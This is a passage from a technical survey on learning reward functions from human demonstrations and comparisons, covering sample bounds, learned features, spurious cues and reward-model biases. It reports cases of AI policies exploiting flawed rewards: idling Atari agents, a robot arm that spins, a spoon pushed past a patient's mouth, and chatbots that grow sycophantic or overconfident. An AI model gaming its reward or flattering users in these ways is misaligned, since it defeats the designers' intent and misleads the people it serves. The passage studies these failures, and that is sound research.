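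The distribution over weights can also expose a policy that exploits an error in the reward. For any policy, the learner multiplies each sampled w by the policy's feature totals to get a range of predicted returns. The table gives the results for Beam Rider. Policies A and D are ordinary agents from early and late in training, and the last policy never presses a button.

| Policy | Average predicted return | 5th percentile | True score | Length in steps |
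|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17.1 | 7.9 | 481 | 1,373 |
| D | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 | 2,965 |
| Does nothing | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 | 99,994 |

Doing nothing earns about a thousandth of a point per step on average, which adds up because the game runs until it times out. But the value of each step varies slightly between samples, and over 100,000 steps these differences become very large, so the 5th percentile shows a risk that is not visible in the average.

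The warning was less reliable in two other games. On Seaquest, doing nothing looked good even at the 5th percentile. On Breakout, a policy that scored 401 looked riskier than one that never released the ball, probably because no demonstration had reached the upper bricks. The researchers corrected both estimates by adding one or two more ranked recordings. They noted that the method depends on good features and that detecting a missing feature remains an open problem.

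### Spending human judgments on the features

The methods so far use human data mainly to choose weights. *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (Tian, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses it to adjust the features, leaving nothing to learn in the readout. The paper's method, RAPL, is for robots that work from camera images. It starts with a vision encoder (a network that turns an image into a list of numbers) that has already been trained on a large image collection.

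The user watches sets of three videos of the robot and ranks them. Training adjusts the encoder so that the second-ranked video lies closer to the top-ranked one than the third does. In simulation, the researchers trained only the encoder's last linear layer, which outputs 32 numbers per image.

RAPL measures the distance between two videos by optimal transport. It gives each frame of the first video an equal share of weight, then moves all this weight onto the frames of the second video. It chooses the moves that minimize the total difference between the encoder's outputs for the matched frames, with each difference multiplied by the weight moved. Suppose each video has two frames. The differences are 0.1 and 0.2 if the frames are matched in order, and 0.9 and 0.8 if they are matched crosswise. With half the weight on each frame, the totals are 0.15 and 0.85, so RAPL matches the frames in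 order.

Once the encoder is ready, each frame's reward is the negative of its share of the cost of matching the robot's video to a video of preferred behaviour. In the example, the robot's two frames receive rewards of −0.05 and −0.10. A policy scores well when its video resembles the preferred one in the ways the encoder has learned to emphasise. The reward has no weights of its own, but computing it requires at least one preferred video.

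In one simulated task, a robot arm had to push two objects to a goal together rather than one at a time. With 150 ranked sets from a simulated user, RAPL's policy succeeded about 70 per cent of the time, close to the rate of a policy trained on the true reward. With 25 sets, its success rate was about 45 per cent. A network that learned to output a reward directly from the same 150 sets reached a success rate of no more than about 10 per cent, and it improved only slightly with 300.

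RAPL had one advantage in the comparison, since its reward also used ten expert videos and the direct network's did not. But several other methods also had expert videos and matched frames in the same way, with encoders that the user's rankings hadn't adjusted, and they too stayed at about 10 per cent or below. The adjusted features therefore account for a large part of RAPL's success. In a simpler simulated environment, the direct reward did nearly as well as RAPL at telling preferred videos from disliked ones.

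The researchers then tested a real robot arm on three tasks: lifting a cup by its handle, putting a fork in a bowl without touching the tines, and picking up a bag of chips by its edge. RAPL learned from 20 human rankings per task and then generated 200 artificial rankings, which the researchers used to fine-tune the robot's policy. The table gives the share of 15 trials in which the user approved of the robot's behaviour.

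| Task | Before tuning | RAPL, 20 rankings | Direct reward, 20 rankings | Direct reward, 60 rankings | 100 human rankings, no learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Fork | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Chips | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

A single trial changes the result by about 0.07, so a gap of 0.1 means little. The difference between RAPL and the direct reward at 20 rankings is less likely to be due to chance, since it is at least 0.3 on every task. Using 20 rankings rather than 200 also saves a lot of work, because collecting 200 for one task took about a day.

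### Frozen and fine-tuned features on the same data

RAPL differs from a direct reward in several ways, so a cleaner test of freezing would keep the comparisons and the pretrained model the same and change only the trainable part. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) includes such a test with Qwen3-VL, a model that handles images and text.

Their main method needs no human comparisons. A program takes a caption from the web and changes a detail, such as turning a red fence blue, and a linear head on the frozen model learns to score the original above the altered version. They compared this with 15,000 ready-made pairs from RLAIF-V, a dataset that uses AI feedback instead of human ratings. The table shows how often each reward agreed with the preferred answer on two benchmarks. The first column covers five categories of Multimodal RewardBench, and the second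 covers VL-RewardBench without the items that also appear in RLAIF-V.

| Training pairs | Trainable part | Multimodal RewardBench | VL-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | Linear head | 54.4% | 67.2% |
| RLAIF-V | Head and language layers | 61.3% | 72.7% |
| Altered captions | Linear head | 57.4% | 74.7% |

With the same RLAIF-V pairs, fine-tuning beat the frozen head by about seven points on one benchmark and more than five on the other. With altered captions, the frozen head was four points behind on the first benchmark and two points ahead on the second. These are single runs on the smallest model, and the altered captions contained about 2.4 times as much text as the RLAIF-V replies.

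Fine-tuning the whole network on altered captions may even make the model worse. An earlier series of runs that did this scored 58.2 per cent on all of Multimodal RewardBench, ten points below the frozen head, although the setups differed. One possible explanation is that a network free to change its features learns to spot altered text, which is not what the benchmark's human raters were judging.

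The head on the frozen model has only a few thousand parameters and takes about a thousandth of the computation of fine-tuning. With the largest model, it agreed with the preferred answer on 72.4 per cent of VL-RewardBench, compared with 65.8 per cent for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. But the head doesn't capture all of the model's ability to judge answers. On another benchmark, the head scored 59.9 per cent, while the same model scored 64.6 per cent when it wrote out its own judgment of two answers.

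One of the two choices that mattered most for the frozen head was which layer it read. Reward models usually read the last layer, but an intermediate layer was 5.8 points better on a mid-sized model. Li and colleagues used a labelled benchmark to choose the layer, so the method still relies on some human judgment.

The choice of comparisons also affected the results. The researchers trained two heads on different quarters of the altered captions, chosen by how easily a separate image-and-text model could detect the change. The heads scored 59.7 and 60.3 per cent on the five categories but 72.0 and 78.4 per cent on a test of detecting false descriptions. Both heads used the same features, so the difference came entirely from the comparisons used to set their weights.

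The researchers also retrained the head on the mistakes of the model it was meant to judge. A program checked that model's captions for objects that weren't in the picture and paired good captions with bad ones. The new head scored 61.5 per cent on VL-RewardBench, lower than the 66.9 per cent of a head trained on altered captions. But when it chose the best of 16 captions, the share that mentioned an absent object was 5.1 points lower than among the model's default captions, an improvement the heads trained on altered captions had not achieved. The same program supplied the labels and measured the result, so the gain may not extend to other kinds of error.

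## How much human data each approach needs

A reward learner may have only ten parameters to estimate if it fits weights to an engineer's list of features, a few thousand if it fits a small readout on frozen features, and millions if it is trained end to end. Learners with fewer parameters to estimate usually need fewer demonstrations or comparisons, but the saving depends on whether the features are right and on how much work went into producing them.

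### Demonstrations per feature

Abbeel and Ng proved how many demonstrations are enough for their method, which finds a policy with the same average feature totals as the expert. The learner has to estimate those averages from m demonstrations, which differ from one another, so the estimate is never exact. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy's return falls short of the expert's by no more than ε if

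m ≥ 2k/(ε(1−γ))² · log(2k/δ)

where k is the number of features and log is the natural logarithm. The proof has three steps.

1. Each feature lies between 0 and 1, so its discounted total, multiplied by 1 − γ, also lies between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of m independent numbers in this range can stray from its true value. The chance of an error larger than τ is at most 2·exp(−2τ²m).
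2. The chance that at least one of the k averages has such an error is no more than the sum of the separate chances, 2k·exp(−2τ²m). This is the union bound.
3. Set τ to ε(1−γ)/(2√k). If no feature has a larger error, the estimated list of totals lies within ε/2 of the true list, because the distance between two lists of k numbers is at most √k times the largest single gap. The search for a matching policy uses up the other ε/2. Setting 2k·exp(−2τ²m) equal to δ and solving for m gives the bound.

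With γ at 0.9, a tolerance of 1 is 5 per cent of the range of possible returns. With δ at 0.05, the bound is 200k·log(40k), or about 12,000 demonstrations for 10 features and 26,700 for 20. Halving the tolerance quadruples both numbers. Increasing the confidence by cutting δ to 0.005 has a much smaller effect, raising the number for 10 features to about 16,600.

The formula does not depend on the size of the state space. A desk with a billion possible mug positions needs no more demonstrations than a desk with a hundred, because the learner estimates only k averages in either case. The larger desk needs more computation, since the method solves a planning problem in every round.

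The bound of 12,000 demonstrations is impractically high because it has to hold in the worst case, where an expert's feature totals jump between the lowest and highest possible values. If a user keeps her cup level on every trip, a single demonstration gives the exact total for tilt.

The third step also requires more demonstrations than necessary. Because the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, errors in the estimated totals can change the return by at most the largest error in any one total. A method that minimised the largest gap between matching totals, instead of the distance between the whole lists, would need only 2·log(2k/δ)/(ε(1−γ))² demonstrations. That is about 1,200 for 10 features and 1,340 for 20, so doubling the number of features would add only 12 per cent.

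### The grid test

Abbeel and Ng measured how many demonstrations their method needed on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, which they divided into 64 square regions. Each region had a one in ten chance of having a positive reward. The learner had one yes-or-no feature per region and watched a simulated expert who acted optimally. Moves failed three times in ten, sending the agent in a random direction.

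The experiments tested the method with all 64 features and with only the features of the regions that carried a reward. They also tested three ways of copying the expert's actions. The first repeated her action in any cell where she had been observed and moved at random elsewhere. The other two used a single rule for each region, based either on how often she took each action there or on her most common action there.

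The method needed only a few demonstrations even with all 64 features, and fewer with the shorter list. Copying the expert cell by cell needed far more demonstrations, because the grid has 16,384 cells and the learner can copy her only in cells she has passed through. Copying by region did better than copying by cell at first but never reached the expert's return, because one rule for all 256 cells in a region is too crude.

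The grid used a γ of 0.99, so returns could range from −100 to 100. For 64 features and a tolerance of 5 per cent of that range, the bound gives about 100,000 demonstrations, several orders of magnitude more than the method needed.

The test favoured the reward-learning method in two ways. That method used exact knowledge of how each action moved the agent, while the copying methods did not. Abbeel and Ng also used the true reward, which a designer would not have, to choose the best of the policies their algorithm produced, and they scored that policy.

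### What flexibility costs

A more flexible reward needs more evidence because more functions fit the same data. Suppose a learner has ten yes-or-no features, which have 1,024 possible combinations. If the reward is a weighted sum and each weight is −1, 0 or 1, there are 59,049 candidate rewards. A learner that can give each combination its own reward of −1, 0 or 1 has 3¹⁰²⁴ candidates, a number with 489 digits. Each time a user says which of two situations she prefers, her answer can at best halve the number of candidates. Identifying one reward therefore takes at least 16 answers for the weighted sum and more than 1,600 for the flexible learner.

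Neural networks usually need less data than such a count suggests, because training tends to find smooth functions before irregular ones. Demonstrations are also ambiguous, as in the coffee detour, where several rewards fitted the same path. Bobu and colleagues point out that the learner needs more demonstrations to tell such rewards apart when it takes more numbers to describe a state.

### Learning the features on other tasks

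A learner can need much less human data if it has already learned the features from other data, as BASIS did from practice tasks in simulation. Du, Hu and colleagues (2020) calculated how much data this can save in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*. They considered T earlier tasks with n₁ examples each and a new task with only n₂ examples. In every task, the correct answer is a weighted sum of the same k features, plus noise. The features are unknown combinations of d raw inputs. The learner fits one feature map to all the earlier tasks, freezes it, then fits k weights to the new task.

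If we leave out constants and logarithms, the error on the new task is at most about

dk/(n₁T) + k/n₂

compared with d/n₂ for a learner that starts from scratch. The feature map contains d × k numbers, and all n₁T earlier examples help to estimate them. The new examples only have to determine the k weights.

Suppose there are 1,000 raw inputs, 10 features and 50 earlier tasks with 10,000 examples each. With 200 examples of the new task, the error is 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.07. A learner starting from scratch would need about 14,300 examples to reach the same error. The new user supplies far fewer examples, but the earlier tasks required 500,000.

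The guarantee requires the weights of the earlier tasks, taken together, to use all k features to a similar degree. If every earlier task rewarded only level cups and short paths, nothing in the examples would lead the learner to build a laptop feature, however many it saw. The inputs must also vary in the earlier tasks wherever they vary in the new one. If the laptop always stood in the same corner, the learner would learn little about laptops elsewhere.

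A language model's hidden state may contain thousands of features, so k/n₂ is not small for a reward model with a linear head. Du and colleagues have a separate result for large feature maps, where the reduction in data depends on how few directions the earlier tasks' weights effectively span. Their theory covers numerical answers with random noise, whereas a comparison gives only a preference for one option. Its numerical results therefore don't apply to human comparisons, although the division into a large amount of shared data and a small amount per user probably does.

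### Teaching features one at a time

A user can also teach the robot the features herself. In 2022, Bobu and colleagues tested a method called FERL, in which the user provides a new kind of input, the feature trace. To teach distance from the laptop, the user places the robot's hand directly above the laptop and moves the hand away until she is comfortable with the distance. The method assumes that the feature's value falls steadily along the trace.

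A trace with 31 recorded states gives 465 ordered pairs, and in each pair the earlier state should have the higher feature value. Neighbouring states are nearly alike, so these pairs contain much less information than 465 separate judgments. A small neural network learns the feature from the pairs, using the same formula that reward models use for comparisons. A second loss pushes all the traces to start at the same high value and end at the same low one. After learning the features, the learner fits a weighted sum of them to a few demonstrations or to pushes on the moving arm.

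The researchers used a robot arm with seven joints and taught it six features, including height above the table, distance from a laptop and distance from a person. They compared each learned feature with its true formula at 10,000 states across the arm's reach. The table and laptop features were accurate after only four traces. A feature that penalised the space above and between two objects needed more traces and was still blurred after ten.

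The researchers' choice of raw inputs affected how much data the method needed. Joint angles and object positions fully determine the scene, but the networks learned better when the researchers also computed and supplied the positions of the joints. When given all 97 available numbers, the networks learned coincidental patterns in the data, so for most features the researchers used only the 27 numbers that give the positions of the joints and objects. For the two-object feature, cutting these to the nine that mattered let the network capture the feature's finer details.

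They then compared FERL with deep IRL, in which a network learns a reward from the same 27 numbers using demonstrations alone. In one set of tests, the robot started with some features but lacked one that mattered. The deep network received the same starting features and up to ten demonstrations. FERL received up to ten traces, each about half as long as a demonstration, plus pushes to set the weights. FERL's reward was closer to the true one at every amount of data. The deep network's error didn't fall consistently as demonstrations were added, and it depended heavily on which demonstrations the network was given.

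In the other tests, the robot started with no features. The table shows the most data each method received. The state counts are estimates based on the average lengths of a trace and a demonstration.

| Features in the true reward | FERL input | FERL states | Deep IRL input | Deep IRL states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 traces, 1 demonstration | 374 | 10 demonstrations | 640 |
| 2 | 20 traces, 2 demonstrations | 748 | 20 demonstrations | 1,280 |
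| 3 | 30 traces, 3 demonstrations | 1,122 | 30 demonstrations | 1,920 |

FERL again learned a reward that was closer to the true one overall, with less data. To check how well the rewards generalised, the researchers planned paths between 100 random pairs of start and end points and scored them by the true reward. Deep IRL's paths were as good as FERL's when only height above the table mattered, but FERL's were better with two or three features (p = 0.01).

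The researchers also fitted a weighted sum to the outputs of up to ten random, untrained networks. This did worse than the deep network, even though it had few weights to learn. Having fewer weights to learn reduces the data needed only if the features describe what matters.

### Novice teachers

All the results so far came from people who knew how the algorithm worked. For the user study, the researchers recruited twelve people from their campus, all with a technical background. Because of the pandemic, participants used a cursor to drag a simulated arm instead of moving the real one. After practising on one feature, each gave ten traces for each of three others. The features they taught were much closer in quality to the experts' than to an untrained network's. The gap between novices and experts was not statistically significant (p = 0.096), though a study of twelve people could easily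 miss a real difference.

Bobu and colleagues then built rewards on the novices' features. When the robot was missing only one feature, FERL beat deep IRL, even though deep IRL had expert demonstrations from the real arm. When novices had taught every feature, FERL had no reliable advantage, probably because the errors in several features combined. The researchers blamed how hard it is to trace paths in three dimensions with a mouse and expected better results on a real arm. Experts supplied the pushes and demonstrations that set the weights, so no novice taught a complete reward.

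### Counting the teacher's effort

Bobu and colleagues tried to make the comparison fair by giving deep IRL more recorded states than FERL. If the robot records at a steady rate, deep IRL's teacher also spent more time moving the arm. However, FERL's teacher made slightly more separate movements for the three-feature reward, 33 compared with 30 for deep IRL. They did not measure how long either kind of teaching took, including the time to reset the arm and decide what to show next.

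The comparison also leaves out the work of deciding which features matter. The researchers told each teacher which features to teach, but a user at home would have to work out that she cares about the laptop and the cup's tilt, and then teach each separately. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test this, and that people may struggle to teach abstract features such as comfort.

Hand-engineering would have taken less work for these particular features. The laptop feature takes one line of code, and the researchers already had formulas for all six features because they needed them to measure errors. Traces would be most useful for features that nobody can write down, but the study did not test any. A laptop feature taught once with FERL could also be reused in later tasks, a possible advantage that the study did not count.

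Deep IRL never received more than 30 demonstrations, and Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that it might match FERL if given more. The study therefore shows that FERL learned more from small amounts of data, but not how many demonstrations deep IRL would need to catch up.

### How reward quality grows with comparisons

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, measured the effect of much larger amounts of data by training reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons of chatbot replies. A much larger reward model, with 70 billion parameters, labelled the comparisons in place of people, and the researchers treated its scores as the true reward. For each of 128 new prompts, they generated up to 8,192 replies and recorded the true reward of the reply that the trained model scored highest.

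Selecting from too many replies can exploit the trained model's errors, so these results use the number of replies that gave the highest true reward. That reward grew roughly in proportion to √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest model, this curve explained 99.2 per cent of the variation, while a straight line in M explained 57.1 per cent. If the curve continues to hold, gaining as much again as between 600 and 300,000 comparisons would take about 1.2 billion comparisons in total. A plain logarithm fitted the smallest model's results almost as well, and would put the total at 150 million.

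Aouad and colleagues explain the slow growth with a simple model in which every possible reply has its own independent reward. The learner can then only choose the best of the replies that appeared in its comparisons, and M comparisons contain at most 2M replies. If rewards follow a bell curve, the best of 100 replies is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 is only about 3.9 above.

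This model has no features, so comparing two replies gives no information about a third. The trained reward models did generalize to new prompts, but their results followed the same curve. Features may therefore raise the curve without changing its shape. The result also held approximately when random noise reversed a third of the labels, but the researchers have not tested it with human raters, whose errors may be less random.

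Collecting more comparisons may not help if they are of poor quality. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compared reward models trained on each of the popular public preference datasets, on all of them combined, and on its developers' own curated mixture. The model trained on the curated mixture did best. The developers had an interest in that result, but the weaker performance of the model trained on the combined data suggests that the number of pairs was not the main limit.

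Fewer pairs can be enough if each pair is more informative. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) tested a linear head on a frozen language model, using pairs that compared the best of N replies with a random one or the worst one. The head was as accurate after 2,048 pairs with N at 16 as it was after 8,192 pairs with N at 2. A reward model picked the best replies. If people had picked them, they would have had to read 32,768 replies for the smaller set, twice the 16,384 for the larger one.

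Knowing how strongly people prefer one reply over another can also reduce the number of pairs needed. In *ResponseRank* (2025), a method that uses agreement between raters matched the standard method on the RewardBench 2 benchmark with about 30 per cent fewer pairs. But measuring agreement requires several people to judge each pair, so the method may not reduce the total number of human judgments.

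## Learned rewards that rely on the wrong cues

The coffee robot's user demonstrated a curved path that avoided her laptop, and more demonstrations at the same desk could not show whether she cared about the curve or the laptop. Comparisons between paths have the same problem if every path she approves curves around the laptop and every path she rejects runs straight over it. A learner that rewards the curve has learned a spurious feature, one that correlates with approval in the training data but is not what the user wants.

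### How optimisation pulls two cues apart

Let "clear" be 1 if a path avoids the laptop and 0 if it doesn't, and let "turning" be the path's total bending in quarter turns. The approved detour has clear = 1 and turning = 2, and the rejected straight path has 0 for both. The learner fits the reward w₁·clear + w₂·turning to comparisons between these two paths.

If both weights start at zero, w₂ grows twice as fast as w₁, because the two paths differ twice as much in turning as in the feature that w₁ weights. If training stops when the detour leads by 5 points, w₁ is 1 and w₂ is 2, so turning accounts for 4 of the 5 points. The loss doesn't correct this, because w₁ = 5 and w₂ = 0 would give the same lead.

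| Path | Clear | Turning | Learned reward | User approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detour around the laptop | 1 | 2 | 5 | Yes |
| Straight path over the laptop | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Straight path, laptop on a shelf | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| One full loop above the laptop | 0 | 4 | 8 | No |

Only the first two paths appear in the user's comparisons. If the designer sets some comparisons aside to test the reward, the reward ranks all of them correctly. But a policy trained on the reward searches among every path the arm can take, and circling above the laptop scores higher than the detour, with three loops scoring 24.

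A more varied test set might not reveal the fault either. Suppose ten of 1,000 test comparisons are between a straight path that avoids the laptop and a curved path over it. The reward gets all ten wrong, giving the straight path 1 point and the curved path 4, but its accuracy on the whole test set is still 99 per cent.

### Accurate rewards and failed robots

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) produced this kind of failure in simulation. In their three main tasks, a robot arm reached for a target, fed a patient with a spoon or scratched an itch on a person's arm. The researchers trained an expert policy on each task's known true reward and made worse versions by replacing a share of the expert's actions with random ones. They compared every pair among 324 recorded paths, 52,326 comparisons in all, and labeled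 the path with the higher true reward as better. They then trained a reward network on these comparisons and used reinforcement learning to train a policy on the learned reward. The test comparisons came from 60 other paths made in the same way.

| Task | Accuracy of the learned reward on test comparisons | Success of the policy trained on it | Success of a policy trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
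| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward scored the failed policy higher than the successful one, so weak policy training doesn't explain the failures. On the reaching task, the failed policy scored 45.0 points and the successful one scored 3.4.

The reaching robot folded its arm and spun. In the training data, states with fast joints had slightly higher true rewards, so the reward network gave speed a small positive value. This had little effect at ordinary speeds, but the policy could move the joints much faster than they moved in the data. In the test set, where no arm spun like this, the network correctly ranked a folded arm below a successful reach.

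In the feeding task, the network received the signed difference between the spoon's position and the mouth's. The true reward depended only on the distance between them. Nearly all the recorded paths approached from the front, where moving closer also reduces the signed difference. The network learned to reward a lower signed difference, so the robot pushed the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head.

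Tien and colleagues also compared learned rewards directly with the true one, using a distance measure that doesn't require training a policy. They trained one reward on perfect feeding comparisons and another on comparisons from a simulated user who sometimes chose the worse path. The second reward was closer to the true one on the states in the training data (0.136 against 0.165), so it would have scored better in a test on similar data. But it was further away on the states that policies visited while optimising (0.164 against 0.130).

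As the number of comparisons rose from 780 to 7,140 and then 52,326, success at feeding rose from 6 to 44 and then 60 per cent, but success at scratching never exceeded 1.3 per cent. Removing inputs irrelevant to the true reward, such as joint speeds, greatly improved reaching but did not help feeding, where the problem was how the network used a relevant input.

Two other remedies failed. The researchers penalised policies for visiting states unlike those in the reward's training data, but the policies exploited the penalty too. In a preliminary experiment, they repeatedly retrained the reward on comparisons of new paths from the current policy, as Christiano's group had done, but the behaviour was still poor after 50 rounds.

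The study shows that test accuracy can be misleading, but not how often. It used tasks chosen because they exhibited the problem, and a program supplied the comparisons. In a simulated running task whose true reward depended almost entirely on forward speed, the learned reward roughly agreed with the true one after training on 7,140 comparisons.

### Telling the learner why

In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) had a simulated robot handle the larger of two cubes. During training, they deliberately always made the larger cube red for picking and pulling and blue for pushing and placing, so within each task colour identified the right cube as reliably as size did. They then swapped the colours. The table shows how often rewards learned from camera images preferred the right path.

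| Task | Usual colours, trained on one task | Swapped colours, trained on one task | Swapped, trained on all four | Swapped, trained on all four with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick | 83.3% | 16.7% | 53.3% | 96.0% |
| Push | 100% | 61.0% | 86.7% | 100% |
| Place | 98.0% | 46.0% | 83.3% | 100% |
| Pull | 100% | 5.3% | 58.7% | 98.0% |

Guessing would score 50 per cent, so the single-task rewards for picking and pulling had mostly learned to follow colour. Training on all four tasks helped, probably because the larger cube was red in some tasks and blue in others.

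The last column shows ReCouPLe, which adds a short reason to each comparison, such as "the cube is larger". A frozen language model turns the reason into a list of numbers ψ, which gives a direction in the space of path features. The learner splits the features φ of each path into a part along that direction, (φ·ψ/‖ψ‖²)ψ, and a remainder. It trains the reward from the first part to explain the user's choice and pushes the reward from the remainder to be equal for both paths. For the coffee robot, the reason "because it stays away from the laptop" would discourage the learner from using turning to explain the user's choice.

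The remedy was less effective in other settings. With images but only two training tasks, accuracy on picking with swapped colours was 70.7 per cent. When the network received object positions and other state variables instead of images, reasons raised four-task accuracy on picking from 70.7 to 77.3 per cent, but lowered it on pulling from 90.7 to 86.0 per cent. Not every comparison needed a reason. In a two-task experiment without images, accuracy on picking was 78.3 per cent when a quarter of the comparisons had reasons and 82.0 per cent when all of them did. A program wrote all the reasons, and they were always correct, whereas real users may give vague reasons or none.

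In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti used the reward model's uncertainty to choose which comparisons to request.

### Length, confidence and agreement in reward models

Reward models for chatbots have many more cues available, and researchers have known about some of them for years. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Singhal and colleagues that reward models often favour long replies whether or not they are helpful. Also in 2024, Sharma and colleagues found that five leading chatbots consistently showed sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), they also found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply people preferred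 in the HH-RLHF comparisons. Comparisons may not be the only source of sycophancy. Some researchers have found it in models before any training on comparisons, although others could not reproduce this in OpenAI's models.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of this remains. It tested an older reward model built on DeBERTa, a small language model, and four newer ones, including the model that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time.

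The test for length bias used school mathematics problems and paired a wrong answer with either a short correct one (171 words on average) or a padded correct one (477 words). The old model did no better than chance when the correct answer was short, but usually chose it when it was padded. Several newer models did the opposite, preferring the wrong answer more often when the correct one was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length and seem to have overcorrected.

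All five models also preferred a confident wrong answer to the same answer expressed with doubt. When only the correct answer was hedged, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 per cent.

To measure agreement, the researchers selected questions that each reward model answered correctly on its own, then added a user's suggestion to the prompt. Ideally, a model would agree with all of the correct suggestions and none of the wrong ones.

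| Reward model | Sided with a wrong suggestion | Sided with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |

DeBERTa's results may reflect instability more than flattery, because correct suggestions also made it abandon many answers it had got right. The AllenAI model shows a clearer tendency to favor the user's view, since it agreed with almost every correct suggestion and more than half of the wrong ones.

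A reward model that relies on the wrong cues can still score well on a benchmark, because the benchmark may contain the same cues. *UNMASK* (2026) searched RewardBench 2 for surface features that predict which reply is labelled better. In one of the benchmark's six parts, nine of the ten strongest predictors concerned length or formatting. In the safety part, apologetic refusals predicted the label perfectly wherever they occurred. The search found no such cue in the part that tests whether replies follow precise instructions.

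### Changing the training pairs

One remedy is to add comparisons in which relevant and irrelevant cues no longer occur together. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses a language model to improve or damage an answer in one respect that matters, such as accuracy, while keeping everything else as similar as possible. The edit may still change the formatting by accident, so the method also takes two answers to one question, attaches them to an unrelated question and labels the pair a tie. If the reward model favors bullet points, the tie trains it to give them no credit when the content is irrelevant.

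*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested extra training pairs of this general kind, each setting the reply people preferred against a rejected reply with a biased feature added. Training on these pairs reduced the reward model's preference for all five features tested, with the largest corrections for jargon and vagueness. But the gap between the model and human raters grew from 12.6 to 17.3 per cent for structured formatting and from 40.6 to 44.4 per cent for sycophancy. The original model already favoured sycophantic replies less often than people did, and the new pairs reduced its preference for them further.

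Whether relying on a cue such as flattery counts as a failure depends on whether the reward model is meant to predict people's ratings or what helps them. Sharma and colleagues found that people sometimes prefer flattery to a correct answer, so a reward model can match human raters and still be wrong about what helps them. Extra comparison pairs can correct a model's reliance on a cue only if the designer has already decided that the cue is irrelevant.

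Other researchers plant a cue so that they know what to look for. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) adds the phrase "Yes, you are right." to a share of the training replies, such as 40 per cent, and *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) checks how often a chatbot trained on the resulting reward uses that phrase. In a similar test, *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) found that a planted opening phrase lowered a standard reward model's performance by 11.4 points on familiar data and 5.8 on unfamiliar data. The drop was much smaller for a model trained to separate the features that cause a preference from those that merely accompany it. However, a fixed phrase is easier to target than real agreement with the user, which takes many forms.

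### Removing a cue from a trained model

Fein and colleagues tried to correct reward models without retraining them. To find a direction for doubt, they collected hidden states for answers with and without an expression of doubt, averaged each group and subtracted one average from the other. They scaled the result to length 1, giving p, and removed that component from the hidden state h before the linear layer computed the reward:

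h′ = h − (p·h)p

With p = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), p·h is 2 and h′ = h − 2p = (0.8, −0.6). This vector has no component along p, so the linear layer can no longer respond to anything in that direction.

The method worked well at reducing reliance on length. In the DeBERTa model, the correlation between reward and length on RewardBench 2 fell from 0.611 to 0.067. Average accuracy across the five models fell from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent. When the corrected models chose the best of 64 answers to mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 62.1 to 62.8 per cent. The method also reduced the penalty on expressions of doubt.

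Removing a single direction did not correct the reward models' bias toward agreeing with the user. It made them agree less often with wrong suggestions, but also with right ones, or caused other losses. The models seem to encode agreement in much the same direction as useful information, so a single subtraction can't separate the two.

### A fixed cue can give way to another

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small chatbot, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with a reward model that Fein and colleagues had tested. They subtracted λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) in a reply. The table compares the results with no penalty and with the strongest penalty, averaged over four runs.

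| Measure | No penalty | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened the replies as intended, but the chatbot became more confident and less accurate. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change, so a developer who checked only that test and reply length would have counted the penalty as a success. Lamparth and colleagues explain the result as a shift from one cue, length, to another, confidence. Hedging makes replies longer, and reward models already favour confidence. Some of the lost accuracy may instead come from the shorter replies, which leave less room for working out an answer.

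They also proved that no score computed on a fixed set of test replies can always distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the tester knows the true reward of every reply. This is because the result also depends on the chatbot that developers start from. In the standard training objective, the ideal trained chatbot gives each reply its original probability multiplied by exp(r/T), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. T is a constant that limits how far training can move the chatbot.

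Suppose a corrected reward model still gives confident replies 2 extra points, and T is 1. Training then multiplies the odds of a confident reply by about 7.4. A chatbot that gives confident replies 0.1 per cent of the time before training ends up at about 0.7 per cent, while one that starts at 30 per cent ends up at 76 per cent, even though the reward model, the correction and the test scores are the same in both cases.

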